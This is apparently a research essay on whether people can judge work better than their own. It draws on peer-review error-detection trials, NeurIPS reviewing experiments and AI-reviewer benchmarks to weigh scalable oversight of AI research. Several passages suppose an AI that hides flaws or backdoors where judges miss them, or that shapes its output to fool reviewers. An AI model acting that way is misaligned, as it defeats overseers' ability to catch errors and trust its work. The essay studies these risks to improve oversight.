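# What peer review, replication and chess show about judging work better than one's own

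## Why use records of human reviewing to predict how well AI work can be judged?

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's paper before a journal or conference accepts it. This is one of several settings where people judge work that they did not produce and sometimes could not have produced. Mathematicians referee proofs that took someone else years to find. Chess players comment on games between stronger players, and laboratories repeat one another's experiments to see whether they get the same result, which is called replication. These settings are old and leave records, so we can count how often the judges were right.

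Records of human reviewing are now relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems write proofs, software and research papers, some of them too difficult for the people who have to check them. A leading proposal for keeping future systems safe is to let AI do much of the safety research, which raises the question of whether we can tell if an AI's research is right when it is better than our own.

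We can plainly judge some AI work. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published attacks its AI had found on cryptographic schemes. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes two of them. One breaks a weakened version of HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages, in a few hours, and anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the keys. The other improves an attack on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Running code does much less to confirm this kind of claim, so somebody has to follow the argument.

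The judge is the person or model that assesses a piece of work, and the generator is the person or model that produced it. The skill gap is how much better the generator is than the judge at producing that kind of work. The skill gap hardly matters for the attack on HAWK, but it may matter a great deal for the attack on AES.

### The case that judging is easier than doing

The hopeful view is that "evaluation is easier than generation". Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, gave this as one of five reasons to believe in OpenAI's plan at the time in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The plan was to train AI systems to do alignment research while people spent their time checking it. If checking research is much easier than producing it, people can supervise research that they could not have done themselves.

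Leike's most exact example comes from computer science. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and P is the class that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, which would mean that some problems are easier to check than to solve. Leike's everyday examples include spectators who can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers also spend far less time assessing an employee than the employee spends working. Leike argued that if those assessments carried no information, companies that skipped them would be beating the rest.

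Academic research is the most important example here, though Leike acknowledged that funding agencies have few tools for telling good research from bad. In an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, separate committees reviewed the same papers. They agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers with the highest ratings. Leike estimated that writing such a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviews of three hours each), or roughly 1% of the effort. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees with the same blind spot will agree about a flawed paper. Leike concluded only that the principle seems to hold at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

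Leike also listed exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Checking whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label promises takes laboratory equipment, so most buyers cannot do it, and the market fills up with poor products. Two further worries concern AI directly. A deceptive generator can put a flaw where the judge does not know to look. For instance, an attacker can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A judge may also have to decide before anybody tries the work out. If a program might be dangerous to run, the judge has only its text, and Leike thought that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding what somebody had hidden in it.

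Leike's answer to such difficulties was partly to help the judge. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) described a second AI that points out a suspected bug and gives the input that triggers it, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding one. Methods like this, which let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI, are called scalable oversight.

### Programs that halt, and refrigerators

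John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objected that the computer science behind the slogan concerns NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the belief that P and NP differ amounts to the belief that, among such problems, checking is easier than solving.

Wentworth then gave an opposite example, a problem whose solutions are easier to produce than to check. Anybody who can program can write, in one line, a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes rather than running for ever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

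In the comments under Wentworth's post, one defender of the slogan replied that a judge need not accept whatever arrives. If I ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is taller by a ten-millionth of an inch, I can ask for a taller one. If I ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether yours does, I can ask for a simpler one. A critic answered that this works only against a careless generator, because a clever one will look for a program that seems obviously fine and isn't. The defender said that somebody else could then point out the trick, and that entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code are fairly easy to recognise once someone has explained them. The critic replied that we would mostly fail to notice the tricks nobody explains, so the shortage of known examples proves little.

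Another comment pointed out that if a judge can solve a problem, checking an answer never has to take more work than finding one, because the judge can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem again. A judge who is less skilled than the solver does not have this guarantee.

The defender's last suggestion was to stop arguing and measure. In fields with a ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judge's opinion, one can find out whether spotting a flaw takes an hour, a hundred hours or special training. Leike explained in the 2023 talk why this is hard to do for advanced AI. A good test needs real tasks that people cannot judge unaided, but such tasks usually lack the known answers that the test also needs. Leike proposed damaging good answers on purpose and seeing whether judges notice. Journals had tried much the same by giving their reviewers papers with planted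 errors. In other human records, the ground truth emerged later, when an experiment failed on repetition or a gap in a proof was found. The main reason to consult these records is that they include known answers against which to check the reviewers' judgments.

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which sets out a disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about delegating work to AI. Wentworth thinks the bottleneck is the incompetence of whoever delegates. People who thoroughly research any object in their house will usually find that it is bad in some way they never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Makers have no reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. A comment under the post extends this to science, using the example of a paper about a protein's role in inflammation after skull surgery.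 A reader can look for signs of manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its main result is right.

Defenders of delegation answered that Wentworth had changed the claim, since a buyer who misses a refrigerator's faults still finds it far easier to choose one than to build one. That is correct, but it also shows how weak the slogan is. A judge may spend a hundredth of the generator's effort and still miss most of what is wrong. Anyone who has to rely on the work needs to know how many flawed pieces get through.

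### What a catch rate leaves behind

Two numbers describe a judge for this purpose. The catch rate is the share of flawed works, or of the flaws within one work, that the judge detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound works, or of the sound steps within one work, that the judge marks as flawed. The two versions of the catch rate can differ. A reviewer who finds three of the ten flaws in a paper has caught 30% of the flaws, but may still rightly reject the paper and so catch the flawed work.

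Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of flawed papers and passes every sound one. If 10 of 100 papers are flawed, the reviewer rejects 3 and accepts the other 7 along with the 90 sound papers, so 7 of the 97 accepted papers are flawed, or about 7%. If 50 of the 100 are flawed, the same reviewer rejects 15 and accepts the other 35 along with the 50 sound papers, so 35 of the 85 accepted papers are flawed, or about 41%.

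In general, if a share *p* of the papers is flawed, the judge's catch rate is *c*, and the judge raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the sound papers, then the flawed share of the accepted papers is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

So a respectable journal may publish few flawed papers largely because its authors submit few. If half the submissions were flawed, a reviewer would need to catch about 92% of the flawed ones to bring the accepted papers back to 7% flawed. The formula also shows why a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. A reviewer who rejects 30% of all papers at random catches 30% of the flawed ones but also rejects 30% of the sound ones, so the flawed share stays the same.

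A reviewing process may have served a field well because most of the work it received was sound. Nobody knows in advance what share of an AI's research will be sound, so the same process may not work as well for AI.

### Do people accept bad arguments too easily?

The calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but it may change once a generator learns what the judge lets through. Some readers objected on these grounds to Leike's plan, which aimed for a minimal viable product, meaning an AI just good enough to speed up alignment research. Selecting research because it looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Training or selecting for a judge's approval favours whatever the judge accepts, right or wrong, an effect called optimisation pressure.

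A defender replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics and physics, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, and the defender thought alignment probably lies between those fields and the ones that rely on complicated judgement. The defender added that if nobody can evaluate alignment proposals, a human who found the solution could not convince anyone either. Another reader worried that convincing people would be too easy, because informal arguments with hidden flaws often persuade people, as they have many times in the histories of philosophy and cryptography.

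The test case was cryptography. The defender thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. The critic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much work as learning what a good cipher must withstand, and even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. On the critic's account, judging only looks easy because earlier generations did the work it depends on, which is a serious point about any young field. But the fraction is a guess, and it doesn't affect the defender's narrower claim that someone who has found a real attack can usually show others that it works.

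One commenter used invented numbers to illustrate the fear that wrong work will persuade reviewers. Suppose that, among all texts of a certain length, 2^200 look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A process that picks at random among the good-looking texts finds a correct one with probability 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100, about one chance in 10^30. More scrutiny of the same kind cannot help, since every candidate has already passed it. The defender objected that the count applies equally to human authors, who do sometimes write correct papers. They manage it because they do not pick at random from everything that would persuade a reviewer. The odds therefore depend on how the generator arrives at its work. Both sides could accept this, though the commenter doubted that anyone could follow an AI's route to its answer as they would a colleague's.

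### Judging the work and judging where it came from

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which relies on what the judge knows about how, and by whom, the work was produced. For example, one can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or by asking about the authors' reputation and who reviewed the book.

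Most real judging mixes the two, often without the judge noticing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This judgement about the story rests on an assumption about Bob, that he probably could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were vastly more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's checks of an employee's code may catch every innocent mistake but none of the bugs the employee has carefully hidden, so the checks are enough only if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee.

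Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic about a large part of research. In what the essay calls "normal science", which includes physics, biology, computer science and mathematics, humanity's record of evaluating research is "fairly strong", with clear progress and wide agreement among experts. Carlsmith credits experiments, which keep ideas in contact with data, and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Evaluation is harder where these are weaker, as in economics, which can seldom run controlled experiments. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and disagreements last a very long time. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science and some of it is conceptual. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the claim is milder,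 that the sciences have a "decent track record", or at least a better one than philosophy's.

The claim is plausible, but it describes whole sciences over many decades. A field can make steady progress while its reviewers miss most errors, as long as later experiments expose the errors that matter. It would be wrong to credit the reviewers for that progress, and worse to expect the same success where experiments come too late. Carlsmith also grants in a footnote that science has rarely had to withstand deliberate sabotage, and wonders whether an Einstein could have led physics astray on purpose.

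### What has to match before a record carries over

Four conditions recur in these disputes, and a record of human reviewing helps predict how well AI work can be judged only to the extent that they match in both cases. One is the skill gap, which determines whether the judge could redo the work, or at least follow it. Another is effort, which can make up for some of what the judge lacks. The defender in the exchange over Leike's proposal expected a judge who read only briefly to be easy to fool, but thought that under long scrutiny by informed critics, a generator would soon find it easier to do good work than to fool them.

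The third condition is the author's incentive to please or deceive the judge. An honest author's mistakes fall more or less at random, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate an AI's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The last condition is whether later events show if the judgment was right. In chess, as Leike remarked, one can look at who won. A judge who has to approve a safety argument before anyone switches the system on can't check the outcome first, and may not get a second attempt.

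Peer review records need careful interpretation when studying the skill gap, because most reviewers are about as skilled as the authors they review. A reviewer who could have written the paper but overlooks an error in it may have rushed, trusted a colleague, or never seen the raw data. None of these is a lack of ability, so the missed error is not necessarily evidence about weaker judges. More reading time should help a human or an AI model catch errors that were missed through haste, but neither more time nor a more able reader will help if the paper lacks the information needed to find the error.

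## How many known errors do expert reviewers find?

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, an editor takes or invents a sound paper, adds a fixed number of errors, sends it to the journal's usual reviewers and counts how many of the errors their reports mention. The best-known tests of this kind come from medical journals. Many of the studies these journals publish are randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The rules for running such trials are settled enough that most experts would agree on whether a given step breaks a rule.

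For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious drug trial and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a report. On average, these reviewers found about a third of the major errors. More than two thirds did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

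Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The study tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would improve reviewing, but neither raised the number of weaknesses found. One group of reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the groups' results did not differ significantly, so the low counts are probably not due to reviewers taking a test less seriously than a real submission.

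The largest trial also took place at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues chose three published trials of ways to organise clinical work, disguised where they came from, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers, several months apart, to 607 reviewers, some of whom received training after the first paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers across the whole group found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

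So in all three trials the average expert reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. A skill gap can't explain this, because the *BMJ* papers were straightforward accounts of ordinary trials, and the journal trusted the reviewers to judge such work.

Reviewers noticed some errors much more often than others. In each of the three *BMJ* papers, they most often reported biased randomisation, which means that something other than chance influenced who received which treatment. They were especially likely to miss errors related to the study's context.

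A paper's conclusion also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for methods, although the methods were identical.

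Reviewers also differ widely in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that the reviewers' counts for the first *BMJ* paper had a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of 1.9 errors. It could not have been more than about 1.4 if all the reviewers had been equally good and finding one error had no bearing on finding the next, so some must have been more able or more thorough than others. Callaham and colleagues (1998) found that, among 124 reviewers of a fictitious manuscript, those whose ordinary reviews editors had rated highly reported twice as many of its flaws as those with low ratings.

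### Reviewers who stop at a fatal flaw

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the *BMJ*'s test subjects, objected to this way of counting. In *Peer review not yet sunk* (Times Higher Education, 2015), she recalled reviewing a paper with eight planted errors without knowing that it was a test. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. She thought many reviewers would do the same. An experimenter who counts errors would record five misses, although the editors already knew all they needed to.

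Schroter and colleagues accepted that some of their reviewers may have stopped in this way, and the recommendations partly support the idea. The papers were so poor that reviewers should have recommended rejection. On the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial did so, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. Roughly two thirds of reviewers therefore recommended rejecting the flawed paper, although reviewers caught 29% of the flaws.

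Greenhalgh's objection about stopping early is a good defence of reviewers who rejected the paper, but it can't explain the results of those who didn't. They had apparently found nothing they considered fatal, so they had no reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who rejected it. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues reported that more than 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, against fewer than 40% of the others. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%. If early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, we would expect the reviewers who rejected the paper to have found the fewest errors.

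The verdicts probably also overstate how well reviewers spot bad papers. A reviewer has nine chances to find a reason to reject a paper with nine major errors, but only one chance if the paper has a single serious error. Schroter and colleagues noted that the *BMJ* would not normally send such a poor paper out for review. No comparison group received a sound version of the paper, so we can't calculate the false-alarm rate from these trials.

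### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned their reviewers to three groups. One attended a full-day workshop, another received a package of exercises to do at home, and the third received no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, and most participants expected it to improve their reviews.

On the second paper, two to three months after the training, reviewers in the self-taught group found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors and those in the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Trained reviewers thus found about one more error than untrained reviewers, but still missed about two thirds of them. On the third paper, some six months after the training, the untrained group found 2.71 and the trained groups 3.37 and 3.18. That difference was no longer significant after the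 researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer did at the start.

Training had a more lasting effect on the recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, against 76% of the untrained group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. The package may have taught people to act on the flaws they found, or it may have made them harsher towards papers in general. Without a sound paper for comparison, there is no way to tell which.

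Other attempts to improve reviewers quickly have done no better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four randomised trials of workshops, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials varied a good deal. It also reports that the *BMJ* reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper, whether or not they had received training. Schroter and colleagues pointed to earlier observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. The large differences between reviewers may therefore reflect years of education. A journal can't provide that in a day, though it can choose reviewers who already have it.

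### Does adding reviewers help?

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, so an error that one reviewer misses may still come to light. Suppose that each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a particular error, and that the reviewers work independently. The probability that all of *k* reviewers miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that at least one of them finds it is

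1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The *BMJ*'s reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors out of nine, so *p* is about 29%, and three reviewers together would find 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. That is more than double the share one reviewer finds, but the benefit of adding reviewers depends heavily on how hard the error is to see.

| Chance that one reviewer finds the error | Chance that at least one of three finds it | Chance that at least one of ten finds it |
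|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 29% | 64% | 97% |
| 60% | 94% | over 99.9% |

An editor who wanted a 90% chance of catching an error that each reviewer spots 10% of the time would need 22 reviewers.

The 64% figure is too high for a real paper, because some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose a given reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. One reviewer still finds 2.58 of the nine errors on average (3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.13). But three reviewers together now find only 4.9, or 54%, and about 95% of the errors they miss are hard ones. Any spread in difficulty around the same average lowers the combined catch rate.

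In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to search for errors in the tables and figures of a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure. That study contained 39 discrepancies that nobody had planted, meaning statements that could not all be true, such as a percentage that was impossible for a group of 200 patients. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Those who spent longer, or who had published more papers, did slightly better.

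Half of these readers were medical students, and they typically spent 20 minutes on the task, so their catch rate is a poor guide to what a journal's reviewers would find. Their misses are more informative, because they show that some discrepancies were harder to see than others. If all 39 had been equally hard to see, 260 readers would almost certainly have found every one between them, even at a catch rate of 4.7% each. But only 18% of the readers noticed the most visible discrepancy, and nobody noticed that the paper implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4. The readers did find two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed in their prolonged analysis, so a large crowd of weaker judges can add to what a few careful ones find.

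### AI reviewers and known errors

AI systems now write many reviews, with or without permission. The company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were entirely AI-written, which broke the conference's rules. Another conference, AAAI-26, openly gave each of its 22,977 main-track submissions an AI review.

Developers often test AI reviewers by comparing their scores with those of human reviewers. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should not be trained to match human scores, because human reviewers have little time and rely on superficial signs of quality. The *BMJ* trials support this argument, since an AI that perfectly imitated the reviewers in those trials would miss about 70% of the serious errors. The paper argues that AI should check a paper's claims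 instead, and testing it on papers with known errors shows how well it can do this.

AI models did poorly on the first large test of this kind. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so a person would have had to read about 16 of its reports to find each known error.

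Within about a year, AI systems did much better on part of the same benchmark. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments, gives more computation to the difficult ones, and has separate AI agents examine each segment. It then merges their reports, using web search to remove references to papers or theorems that don't exist. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested it on SPOT's 29 errors in the equations and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. A single request to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and the full tool found 26 of them (89.7%).

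Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from changes to the test. Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The 21.1% figure also covered every type of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% when Son and colleagues allowed it four attempts. The gap between 55.2% and 89.7% is better evidence of progress, since both figures come from the same model, errors and grader, but it doesn't account for false alarms.

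The reason not to run a model many times is that false alarms add up. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that reports 10 issues per run, with a 10% chance that the critical one is included. After ten runs, a person would have about 100 issues to check. By the calculation used above for human reviewers, the chance that the critical error was among them would still be only 65%.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also gave each AI reviewer an unaltered copy of every paper, a control that the human trials lacked. Their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves cited papers, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61.3% in astrophysics and 81.1%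 in machine learning. On the unaltered copies, most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives.

Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest for these systems to find. A reviewer generally has to know a paper or read it to discover that an author has misreported it. Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the literature seems to be better represented in the models, several systems that were not required to look up every citation did at least as well as Skepthical.

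The differences between models were larger still. Given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The same Gemini model found 55.2% of the errors in the SPOT subset, so a model's catch rate on one test may be a poor guide to its rate on another with different errors and instructions. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews, found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field it was trained on. A model that small might have failed with any training, but the result is not encouraging for attempts to produce a good reviewer by imitating human reviews.

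### Do AI reviewers find what people miss?

In the clearest cases, authors had missed errors in their own papers. Google offered its tool to authors preparing submissions to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said it had found a problem in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix, as did 35.4% of 733 ICML authors. One author described a bug that "evaded us for months". STOC reviewers rarely check a proof in full, so Jayaram and colleagues reasonably think many of these errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

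In the same surveys, only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and false claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. Authors who had a good experience may also have been more willing to answer.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure that combines the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About 26% of the issues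 that the AI reviewers found were ones that no human reviewer had raised.

Most of the incorrect AI criticisms arose because the AI reviewers did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplementary files, or exaggerated minor problems. A specialist is well placed to catch misunderstood conventions and exaggerated problems, which is a good reason to have people and AI review the same paper.

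A panel of only AI reviewers may add less than its size suggests. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, and pairs of human reviewers in only 3%. Overlap does not prove that two reviewers share blind spots, since two excellent reviewers would both report the main error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 71 of them at about 30 cents a paper. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but all eleven systems and settings tested found 93 in total.

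If those eleven had missed errors independently of one another, each error would have had about a one in 6,500 chance of escaping all of them, and probably none of the 100 would have. Seven did, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Without such statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems noted that they were missing. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would have asked about them, which is plausible, though no human reviewer took the test.

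The lack of human reviewers also means that GPT-5.5's 71% can't be compared directly with the 29% found by the *BMJ*'s reviewers. The papers and errors were different, and those reviewers could stop as soon as they had seen enough. In the tests by Litvak and by Zubeldia and colleagues, AI models helped to prepare the errors and judged whether the AI reviewers had found them. Errors that one model generates may be unusually easy for another to detect. But companies have released stronger models since Litvak ran the last of these systems in June 2026, so current ones may well do better.

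A person also still has to decide which complaints are right. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody has checked how many were correct. Leike expected confirming a bug to be much easier than finding it, and that is surely true of an arithmetic error. But when the complaint is that a step in a long proof fails, the author or editor may need hours to find out whether the proof or the AI reviewer is wrong.

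## How well do judges pick out the very best work?

A reviewer who finds a fatal error can reject a paper without asking how good it would otherwise have been. Choosing between two sound papers takes a different ability, because the reviewer has to decide which is more original or important. People judging work better than their own need this ability more, since such work may contain few errors. It is also harder to test, because experimenters can't add excellence to a paper the way they can add an error and then count how many reviewers notice it.

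### Sending the same paper to two committees

One partial test is to see whether two groups of experts choose the same papers. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference whose reviewing Leike cited, has tried this twice. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had each group review those papers independently. In 2021 the programme chairs repeated the experiment with more papers, and did not tell the committees that anyone else was reviewing the same ones. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

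| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the decisions differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had repeated its reviewing with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The two committees in the 2021 experiment agreed more often on rejections, with each confirming about 85% of the other's. Much of that difference arises because the conference rejects more than three quarters of its papers. A committee that had chosen papers at random, at the same acceptance rate, would have confirmed 77% of the other's rejections and only 23% of its acceptances. These figures alone therefore can't show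 that reviewers recognise bad papers more easily than good ones.

At the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, the committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that this advantage over chance would have been smaller if the conference had been more selective. It would have been 25% if the conference had accepted only 16% of the papers, and 8% if it had accepted only the 3% or so that a committee recommended for a talk or a "spotlight".

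One committee picked 29 papers as top choices and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The committees rejected each other's top choices (26 of 54, or 48%) almost as often as papers the other had accepted as ordinary posters (177 of 347, or 51%). They accepted all six of the top choices recommended for a full talk, but six is too few to prove much.

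Leike's figure of 94% agreement on the highest-rated papers appears to come from this comparison. Nearly all of that agreement is on papers that neither committee chose. Two committees that picked 29 and 25 of the 882 papers at random would also have agreed on about 94% of them.

Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. The organisers considered how many people a paper would interest when they chose the talks and spotlights. They also surveyed the senior reviewers responsible for papers on which the committees had split, and in 48% of the replies the reviewers called the paper borderline. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed, as we should expect given the catch rates in the *BMJ* trials.

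When the 2021 organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors also disagreed about which of two papers was better about a third of the time. They knew the work as well as anyone could, so reviewers may disagree even when they have enough skill and information.

There is little sign that reviewing has become more consistent since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025. The estimates range from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They may be slightly low, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, whereas the experiment found 26.6% among papers that were not withdrawn.

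### How much of a score is one reviewer's opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence divided each score from 2014 into three parts: the quality that all the paper's reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) was opinion that the other reviewers did not share.

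Averaging several reviews should dilute these personal opinions. If *k* reviewers score each paper, the model predicts that the average scores of two committees will have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/*k*),

where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For three reviewers this is 0.75, but the correlation between the real committees was only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence considered this consistent with their model because they compared it with 0.50, which is what the formula gives for single reviews.

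The model therefore probably overestimates how much of a score reflects quality that any reviewer would recognise. One likely reason is that reviewers who discuss a paper move towards one another's scores. In a model fitted to those scores, the resulting agreement counts as a property of the paper, although a new committee would not share it. Huang gives the same reason for the low estimates at ICLR.

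### Which papers turned out to matter?

Committees can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with how often other papers had cited each submission seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

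Reviewers probably do find it harder to rank the best papers, but this explains only part of the gap between the correlations for rejected papers (0.22) and accepted papers (0.05). Accepted papers mostly have high scores that lie close together, and a narrow range of scores shrinks any correlation. If scores and citations both followed a bell curve and were equally closely related at every level of quality, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three quarters of papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that. Reviewers were not especially good at ranking the rejected papers either, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

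The best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was how confident the reviewers were in their reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also helps a paper get cited. If so, the reviewers were responding to something useful, but a generator could learn to write clearly without doing better research.

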